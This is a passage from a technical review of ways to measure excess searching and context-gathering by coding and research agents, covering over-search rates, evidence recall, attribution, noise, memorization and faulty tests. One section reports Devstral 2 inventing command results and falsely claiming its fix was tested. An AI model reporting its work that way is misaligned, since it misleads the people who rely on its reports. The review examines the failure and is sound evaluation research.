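To find wrong answers for the second rate, they compared the agent's answers with GPT-4o's. The over-search rate was 20.2 percent for R1-Searcher and 27.7 percent for Search-R1. The under-search rates were higher, at 63 and 34 percent, which suggests that these models skipped necessary searches more often than they ran unnecessary ones. However, the two rates have different denominators, and an error in a step without a search may be a reasoning mistake that no search would have fixed.

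Under this test, a search is unnecessary if it did not change the answer. That judgment relies on hindsight, because the model may not have known that its answer was right. Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions correctly from memory but can't tell which 70. It searches for all of them and gets every answer right. Its over-search rate is 70 percent, yet without the searches it would have made 30 mistakes. Each search raised the chance of a correct answer from 0.7 to 1, so by the value-of-information standard, none was excessive unless its drawbacks outweighed that gain.

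The test also compares two answers with each other rather than with the correct answer. If a search returns an outdated page that repeats the model's mistake, the two answers match and the search counts as unneeded, even though the model needed better information.

*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed the procedure because the added sentence could disrupt the model's reasoning. It gives the model only the search query, as a standalone question, and compares the model's answer with the conclusion the agent drew from the search. By this test, models with ordinary training had over-search rates of 3.8 to 8.4 percent. These lower rates may be due to the test as much as the models, since a query taken out of a longer chain of reasoning often lacks the context needed to answer it.

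The abstract of *HiPRAG* reports that a new training method reduced the over-search rate from over 27 percent to 2.3 percent, but the 27 percent figure comes from the older test. With the same test, starting model and training algorithm, the rate fell from 5.2 to 2.3 percent.

An example in *HiPRAG* shows another weakness of testing a model's memory. A user asks who now runs the company that makes the graphics chip in the latest PlayStation, and the agent searches for the latest PlayStation model. If the model names the PlayStation 5 from memory, the search counts as unnecessary. But the model's memory ends with its training data, and a newer console may have come out since.

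Training a model to avoid unnecessary searches can make it miss necessary ones. When Wu and colleagues penalized only over-searching in a 3-billion-parameter model, its over-search rate fell from 6.1 to 4.9 percent, but its under-search rate rose from 47.5 to 52.7 percent. Penalizing both errors also lowered the over-search rate to 4.9 percent, and it reduced the under-search rate to 38.1 percent.

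The reward can also explain why a model searches too much. *SAAS* (2026), which presents a method for training search agents, reports that when the reward depended on the final outcome, the model relied more and more on search as training went on. Such a reward does not discourage unnecessary searches. Fixed penalties for searching did not solve the problem, because what a model needs to look up changes as it learns.

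### Collections with labelled evidence

On the open web, researchers can't list every document that would support an answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving agents a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents and 830 difficult questions. OpenAI's o3 received each question and its answer, then looked for pages that supported each clue. Annotators marked the supporting passages and checked that the pages together were enough to answer the question. The collection also includes misleading pages, found by searching the web for parts of the questions.

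Questions in BrowseComp-Plus have an average of 6.1 evidence documents, including 2.9 "gold" documents, which contain the final answer. When GPT-4.1 received all the labelled documents, it answered 93.5 percent of the questions, and annotators confirmed that the documents also supported the answers to the rest. The sets are therefore close to sufficient for that model, but nobody tested whether they are minimal. If three documents each contain the answer, an agent may need only one of them, although the benchmark's leaderboard describes gold documents as needed to answer the question.

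The main score is evidence recall, which *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) defines as the fraction of labelled evidence documents retrieved over the whole run. These are the 2025 results for four models, all since replaced. Each model used a neural search tool that matches texts by meaning, the stronger of two main search tools.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Evidence recall (%) | Searches per question |
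|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.1 | 79.0 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 63.5 | 73.2 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.1 | 50.8 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.4 | 36.9 | 8.7 |

The models that searched more found more of the evidence and answered more questions. The amount of searching also depended on the search tool. With BM25, which matches words, GPT-5 made 23.2 searches and answered only 55.9 percent of the questions. An agent may therefore make many searches because its search tool is poor.

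Precision would be far lower than recall. Each search returned the opening passages of five documents, so GPT-5 saw up to 109 results per question. It found about 4.8 of the 6.1 evidence documents, which gives a precision of about 4 percent if no result appeared twice. But its final answers cited only 4.3 documents on average, and 83 percent of those were labelled evidence. As with the code that agents list in *ContextBench*, a score based on the final citations would miss nearly all of the surplus results.

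Much of this surplus was unavoidable, because the agent did not choose the five results and could not judge them before it saw them. The labels also share the problem of hindsight, because o3 already knew the answer when it looked for evidence and so labelled the pages that confirm it. An agent that starts without the answer must also read about wrong candidates to reject them, and all of those pages count as irrelevant.

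How quickly an agent gives up on a wrong candidate answer can greatly affect its score. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored well above Claude Opus 4.7 on BrowseComp-Plus at a similar cost. When a candidate didn't match the clues, GPT-5.5 tended to return to the original question, while Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching for the same candidate. Those extra searches were probably excessive, but they seem to reflect poor judgment about a hypothesis rather than an interest in information for its own sake.

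Chen and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B, an openly available model:

| Effort | Correct answers (%) | Evidence recall (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13.4 | 17.4 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 29.9 | 41.3 | 13.6 |
| High | 34.6 | 49.3 | 23.9 |

Each additional search came with 0.014 more correct answers when effort rose from low to medium, but only about a third as many (0.005) when it rose from medium to high. Higher effort also gives the model more time to reason, so the extra searches may account for only part of these gains.

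Evidence recall becomes less reliable as a collection grows. *CORE* (2026) describes a version of the benchmark that uses the same questions with ClimbMix, a web collection of 400 billion tokens. In a collection that large, many pages may support the same clue. An agent can then answer correctly with low recall if the labels include all of those pages, and useful pages count as surplus if the labels leave some out. When Chen and colleagues added millions of unlabelled pages to their own collection, the percentage of labelled evidence found in the neural search tool's first 100 results fell from 47.7 to 37.6, although some of the new pages that ranked above the labelled ones may have been useful.

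### Questions that one document can answer

Some datasets seem to avoid the problem of labelling because each question was written to require a known number of documents. Wu and colleagues used this number as a standard for over-searching. On the MuSiQue dataset, Search-R1 made more searches than the intended number of steps for 51 percent of the questions, and R1-Searcher did so for 11 percent. But an additional search may only mean that an earlier one failed, and a reader may need more or fewer steps than intended.

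*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) examined the second problem in HotpotQA, a dataset of questions meant to combine two Wikipedia paragraphs. One question asks for the city of the university where the psychologist Ralph Hefferline taught. A reader needs one paragraph to identify the university and another to find its city. In a sample of the questions, only 27 percent required several paragraphs in this way.

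Another 26 percent were solvable from only part of the question, and 8 percent were simple questions about one fact. For 35 percent, a reader could find the answer in one paragraph because the other paragraphs were weak alternatives. If a question asks for a city and only one of the ten paragraphs names a plausible city, the reader can pick that city without following the intended steps.

Graduate students also answered 200 questions with one of the two intended paragraphs missing. Their F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, fell only from 87.4 to 82.1. For most of these questions, a reference set of two paragraphs would include one the reader did not need.

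Whether a task requires a document depends on what else is in the collection. The shortcut works here because the alternatives are weak. In a search of the whole web, many pages would name a plausible city, so the shortcut would fail and the reader would need the second document. A reader who takes the shortcut also has less reason to trust the answer than one who has read both paragraphs. Later datasets tried to remove such shortcuts. MuSiQue joins simple questions so that each step depends on the answer to an earlier one.

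### Removing one document at a time

Leave-one-out attribution measures how much an answer depends on each document the model has read. If D is the full set of documents and d is one of them, then

effect of d = P(answer | D) − P(answer | D without d)

where P is the probability that the model gives the answer. With 100 documents, this takes 101 calculations, one with everything and one for each removal. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes cheaper approximations, such as using a smaller model or testing groups of documents first.

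The method fails when two documents hold the same fact, because each seems unnecessary while the other remains. The same happens with two interchangeable helper functions. Suppose a question asks when a bridge opened, and documents A and B both give the year. The numbers below are invented.

| Documents shown | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 |
| A only | 0.94 |
| B only | 0.94 |
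| Neither | 0.05 |

Removing A lowers the probability by 0.01, and so does removing B, but removing both lowers it by 0.90.

*ContextCite* (2024) reduces this problem by removing sources at random. According to *AttriBoT*, the method repeatedly keeps a random selection of the sources and records how the probability of the original response changes. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which sources were present, and uses each source's weight as its score.

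In the bridge example, if each document is present half the time, the effect of A is 0.01 when B is there and 0.89 when it is not. A and B therefore each score the average, about 0.45, instead of 0.01. (ContextCite measures probabilities on a different scale and shrinks small weights to zero, so its scores would differ.) The scores become less informative as the number of copies grows. With five documents that state the year, the other four are all absent in only 1 of 16 random selections, and each document would score about 0.06.

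Counting facts instead of documents avoids the difficulty. Researchers can group the documents that support each fact and remove whole groups. They can also compute recall as the share of needed facts for which the agent read at least one supporting document. In the example with three facts and 12 documents, the agent's recall is 0.25 by documents and 1 by facts. The annotations in BrowseComp-Plus began as tables that matched each clue with its pages, so measuring recall by facts should be possible there.

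Even then, attribution only covers documents that affect the final answer. It can miss a page that gave the agent the name it needed for its next search, because that page may have no effect on the answer once the agent has found the later page. It can also miss a page that ruled out a rival answer.

### A second source for the same answer

A search can also be worthwhile because it makes an agent more certain of an answer it already has. *AgentHop* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers and the works they cite, includes such a run by Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found both papers it needed, read one section of each, and then opened another section of one paper to confirm a figure of 56 percent before it submitted the right answer. If it already had the figure, that last section would be surplus under every test based on removal.

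Suppose each source gives the right answer with probability 0.8, and a wrong source gives one of ten equally likely wrong answers. After one source, the agent's confidence should be 0.80. If a second, independent source agrees, the probability that the answer is right becomes

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.64 / 0.644 = 0.994

The answer is the same, but the risk of error has fallen from 20 percent to less than 1 percent.

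Whether this justifies the search depends on how bad a mistake is. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −3. With one source, the agent's expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. With two, it can answer when they agree and abstain when they don't, which raises the expected score to 0.64 − 0.004 × 3 = 0.628. The second source therefore adds about 0.43. If a wrong answer scores 0, the agent should answer even when the sources disagree. It is then right 80 percent of the time with either one source or two, so the second adds nothing unless a disagreement leads the agent to a third.

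Many benchmarks give credit only for correct answers, so a mistake scores the same as an abstention. Checking an answer then looks wasteful, even when a careful researcher would insist on it. An agent trained for work where mistakes have serious consequences may still check its answers on a benchmark that gives no credit for checking.

Agreement between sources helps only to the extent that they are independent. If the second page copied the first, the probability stays at 0.80, and if there is an even chance that it did, the probability rises only to 0.88. Web pages often repeat one another, so an agent that reads five versions of the same press release learns little more than it would from one. The agent may have to open a page to discover that it is a copy, but once the copying is obvious, reading more copies is hard to justify.

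Checking answers might reduce a model's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and how often it is right. In BrowseComp-Plus, gpt-oss-20B's calibration error fell from 36 to 28 percent as its reasoning effort rose from low to high and its searches rose from about 2 to 24. The larger gpt-oss-120B's error stayed at about 40 percent while its searches rose from about 2 to 18. These figures don't separate searches made to check an answer from other searches.

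## Errors that affect all the measures

Every measure of needed context, for both coding and research agents, relies on a record of whether a run succeeded, a record of what the agent saw, or both. Errors in these records can be larger than the differences researchers are trying to measure.

### Random variation between identical runs

A language model can give different answers to the same input, even at temperature 0, which should make it always choose the most likely next token. Sam-Bodden measured this by repeating the test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw only the edited code, using the same 70 tasks and prompts. The model resolved 25 tasks the first time and 23 the second. Six outcomes changed, with four tasks passing only in the first run and two only in the second.

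If each changed outcome is equally likely to favour either run, six changes produce these differences:

| Split of the six changes | Difference in tasks resolved | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 5 and 1 | 4 | 0.19 |
| 6 and 0 | 6 | 0.03 |

A difference of two tasks is therefore the most likely result of comparing a method with itself. With seven changes instead of six, two runs of the same method would differ by three or more tasks 45 percent of the time.

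At the same rate of change, two identical runs on 500 tasks would have different outcomes on about 43 of them, and in 95 percent of such pairs the total number of resolved tasks would differ by no more than about 13. That range covers the small losses that Jia and colleagues saw without supporting code, but not their two largest gains from a good selection. The rate is uncertain, since six changes in 70 tasks are consistent with a true rate from about 4 to 17 percent. Sam-Bodden's model also wrote each patch without exploring, and an agent that takes dozens of steps has more chances to diverge between runs.

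Running both conditions on the same tasks removes part of the noise. If each condition used a different sample of 70 tasks, with a success rate of 36 percent in both, the difference in the number of successes would have a standard deviation of 5.7 tasks, because one sample might be easier. With the same tasks in both, the standard deviation is only 2.4 if six outcomes change. Averaging five runs of every task in each condition would reduce it to 1.1. Repeated runs also give evidence about single tasks. If a model succeeds at a task in five of five runs with a file and in one of five without it, the file probably mattered, whereas a single change from pass to fail is weak evidence. But repeated runs can't show whether a result holds for other tasks, which requires a larger sample of tasks.

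Chance also affects removal searches, because each decision depends on the earlier ones. Suppose a context contains ten pieces that the model doesn't need, and the model writes a passing patch 90 percent of the time when its context is adequate. If researchers remove one piece at a time and allow one attempt after each removal, the probability that they keep at least one unneeded piece is 0.65. With five attempts and a rule that at least half must pass, as Jia and colleagues require, the probability falls to 0.08. A lucky pass causes the opposite error, in which the search discards a piece the model needs and every later test starts from an inadequate context.

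### Memory of public repositories

Models are trained on popular open-source projects, so results from those projects may understate how much the same model must read in a company's private code.

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested this by giving ten models only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asking them to name a file that the reference patch changed. On SWE-bench Verified, the models succeeded on 60 to 76 percent of the tasks. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, which did best on that benchmark. The last column leaves out issues that mention a file path or an import statement.

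| Source of the issues | All issues (%) | No path or import in the text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 70 |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59 | 50 |
| Other popular Python projects | 55 | 47 |
| C# projects | 30 | 18 |

The abstract gives 53 percent as the best result on other popular Python projects, slightly below the values in the paper's own chart.

Liang and colleagues interpret the drop on newer issues as evidence that models have memorized particular benchmark tasks. Some of the drop could also come from files that developers added or moved after the models' training. A model could also name the right file without having seen the fix, as an experienced Django developer often could from the issue alone. Whether an agent memorized the task or knows the codebase matters little for measures of needed reading, because either lets it go straight to the file.

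A second test checked whether the models had memorized the fixes themselves. Given only the lines before each changed passage, Claude 4 Opus exactly reproduced at least one passage of the developers' fix in 31.6 percent of the tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 12.1 percent. Some changed passages may be short enough to guess, but both models were tested on the same passages.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much more agents explore when they can't recognize a project. The researchers renamed files, classes and functions, so that Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". A program translated between the real and invented names as the agent worked. The researchers also reworded the issue, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the fault without changing what it did. They ran the projects' tests to check that the reordered and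 rewritten code still contained the bug and otherwise worked as before.

| Model | Resolved, original (%) | Resolved, disguised (%) | Actions, original | Actions, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 20.5 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 46.2 | 99.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | 51.0 | 92.4 |

The first three models attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Gemini attempted only the 300 with the strongest signs of memorization, so its larger drop is not comparable with theirs. Chen and colleagues analysed two models' actions in detail and found that 82 to 84 percent of the additional actions were exploration. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, but submitted the same patch both times.

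The invented names might be harder to work with, whether or not a model knew the project. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release. The disguise increased the model's actions by 8 percent on these tasks, compared with 76 percent on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that most of the extra exploration came from lost familiarity, although they checked only one model.

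The check is weaker evidence about success rates. GPT-5.4-mini resolved 19 of the 110 newer tasks both with and without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise removed about a quarter of the model's successes. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would be only four or five tasks, which random variation could easily hide.

Lost familiarity also makes the results of *RepoMirage* harder to interpret. Altering the repositories, which included renaming the file that needed repair, made agents read almost three times as many files. Some of that extra reading may have replaced what the models remembered about the original layout, rather than showing how they respond when a task needs more context.

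Memory doesn't always remove the need to search. *BenchChecker* (2026), which examines the credibility of bug-fixing benchmarks, finds that a model can remember a patch and still fail because it applies the patch in the wrong place. The issue text can also make reading unnecessary, even if the model remembers nothing about the task. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from an early agent, in which the issue contained the complete solution in 33 percent of cases. Wide reading is less justified on such a task than on one that starts from a vague symptom, so researchers should analyse the two kinds of task separately.

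The best protection against memorization is private code or tasks newer than the model's training data. New public tasks lose this protection once later models train on them. A disguised repository can have different names in every run, but the bug and its fix stay the same, so a model may still recognize them.

A removal test may also count a file as unneeded because the model has memorized it, although an agent in a real project has good reason to check that the file hasn't changed.

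### Tests that give the wrong verdict

Most of the coding experiments decide whether a repair worked by running the project's tests. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4 percent had flawed tests that reject correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks have this fault. The 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, and faulty tests are one reason they fail.

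Tests can also accept wrong solutions. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, in which an average of 7.8 percent of passing patches were incorrect.

A test that is too strict can make an unneeded file look necessary. Suppose a test requires the exact wording of an error message, but the issue doesn't give that wording. A model can then pass only if it sees the wording in a file in the repository, so a removal search keeps that file even though a correct repair doesn't depend on it. If the wording appears nowhere, no context seems sufficient and the task drops out of the results.

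Conversely, a test that is too lenient can make necessary context look unnecessary. In the earlier date-validation example, an agent had to read an existing test to learn which dates the library must reject. If the tests used to grade its patch don't include any of those dates, a patch that accepts them will pass. An ablation that withheld the existing test would then wrongly suggest that the agent didn't need it.

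Faulty tests also make two conditions look more alike than they are. Let p be the true share of correct patches, a the probability that the tests reject a correct patch, and b the probability that they accept a wrong one. Then

measured success = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If the test error rates a and b are the same in both conditions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (1 − a − b). With a = 0.15 and b = 0.10, a real loss of 4 percentage points appears as a loss of 3. This biases results towards finding excess gathering, because the evidence for excess gathering is that success does not fall when an agent reads less. The bias is stronger if agents with less context more often write superficial patches that happen to pass.

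Running the reference patch before an experiment, as Sam-Bodden did, identifies broken test environments. It can't identify tests that are too strict, because the developers' own patch passes those. Researchers can also read the patches for tasks where the results of two conditions differ, which in Sam-Bodden's main comparison would have meant checking only ten tasks. This can expose a false difference between the conditions, but it misses tasks where both patches pass and only one is correct. Finding those requires stronger tests or reviewing all the passing patches.

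### Reads that the records miss

Many agents explore by running shell commands, and researchers have to infer from those commands what the agent saw. *ContextBench* uses regular expressions to extract file names and line ranges from the commands. This works well for a command that prints lines 1 to 100 of a named file. It can fail when a command selects files as it runs, or when a short Python program prints the source of an imported function, because the file's name may never appear in the command.

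In *ContextBench*, agents in the OpenHands harness also have to help record the context they gather. Before a command that prints source code, the agent must write a marker that names the file and lines. The instructions tell it to omit the marker for text searches, on the grounds that these return only metadata. But a text search usually prints the matching lines of code, so a record built from the markers would miss code that the agent saw.

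An agent can also learn about code by running it. Chen and colleagues count short test runs as "probes". In the disguised repositories, probes made up 31 percent of DeepSeek-v4-Flash's additional actions, but less than 4 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's, which were mostly reads and searches. A count of files read would understate how much more information DeepSeek-v4-Flash gathered. A count of pages fetched has a similar problem for research agents, because an agent may find the answer in the text shown with a search result and not fetch the page.

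Comparing every command's output with the repository's text is more reliable. This detects code displayed by searches and scripts, although short lines such as "return None" occur in many files and can't be traced to one. It misses what an agent learns from a program's behaviour, so probes need a separate count.

### Agents' own accounts of what they used

Asking an agent which code it used avoids having to interpret its commands, but the answer may be wrong. *ContextBench* requires agents to list the code they relied on for their patches and reports that they did so accurately, but the check it describes covers only the list's format. A correctly formatted list passes even if it includes code the agent never saw or leaves out code it relied on. The benchmark's measure of evidence drop doesn't show whether the list is accurate, because it relies on the same list.

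An agent's own account of its actions can be unreliable. In one published record, Devstral 2's first response to a Django issue contained 107 commands, along with invented results and a claim that the tests had passed. The harness accepts one command per turn, so it rejected the response and prompted for a single command. The model's next response contained a claim that the fix had been applied and thoroughly tested, and a request to submit it. The first response also contained one of the markers that name a file and lines to be read. A recorder that relied on the marker would have counted a read that never happened.

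*ContextBench* reports that Devstral 2 often behaves this way and suggests that the model saw benchmark tasks or their solutions in training, which would explain why it planned a complete repair before reading any code. The paper also suggests that the model was trained on a different format from the one the harness uses. The record fits both explanations, but the invented results are better evidence of a format mismatch than of memorization. Either way, Devstral 2's few lines per reading step and its high evidence drop may partly reflect this fault rather than its normal way of searching.

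An experiment could test whether an agent's list of the code it needed is accurate. After a successful run, researchers could have the model write the patch again several times, sometimes with only the listed code and sometimes with everything it saw except that code. If the list is accurate, the model should usually succeed with only the listed code and usually fail without it. If it often succeeded without the listed code, then that code was unnecessary, the remaining code contained the same information, or the model had memorized the fix.

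### From one model to another

Minimal sets are specific to a model. The best evidence that they transfer is that the filter Jia and colleagues trained on sets from Qwen3-Coder-30b helped three other models. If the sets mainly reflected how one family of models behaves, Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is from the same family, should have gained the most, but it gained the least. However, it started with only half as much supporting code as the others, so the filter had less to remove.

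The filter's success shows that the sets have something in common with what other models need, but not how often a particular minimal set is sufficient for a different model, because the filter learned from thousands of sets and worked on new issues. A direct test would give the same 3,157 sets to a second model and count how often it succeeds and how often it could succeed with less. The 0.95 overlap in *ContextBench* doesn't measure whether a set is sufficient for a different model either, since it compares sets traced from different patches.

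Models differ so much in how much they read that one model's average is a poor standard for another. In the original repositories of *RepoMirage*, GPT-4.1 read an average of 1.7 files and resolved 38 percent of the tasks. MiniMax-M2.7 read 2.2 files and resolved 78 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro read 17.3 and resolved 71 percent. Most of Gemini's reading was surplus by MiniMax's standard, but Gemini may have needed some of it because it had a weaker memory of the projects or was worse at judging where to look. These averages can't distinguish necessary reading from excess.

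It is also hard to predict whether a set will remain valid for newer models. A context that was sufficient for a weaker model to repair a bug will usually be sufficient for a stronger one. It is less likely to stay minimal, because the stronger model may infer or remember what the weaker one had to read. The exact-match results of Liang and colleagues rose from 12 to 32 percent across four Claude models, so some of the apparent progress in working from less code may come from better memory of these particular projects.

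Researchers have applied only some of these methods to the models of mid-2026. They have counted the actions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on single-attempt repairs. But the sufficiency checks in *ContextBench* used GPT-5, and the minimal sets came from the much smaller Qwen3-Coder-30b. To judge whether a newer agent reads too much, researchers would have to repeat the removal tests with the model that runs the agent, preferably on code outside its training data.
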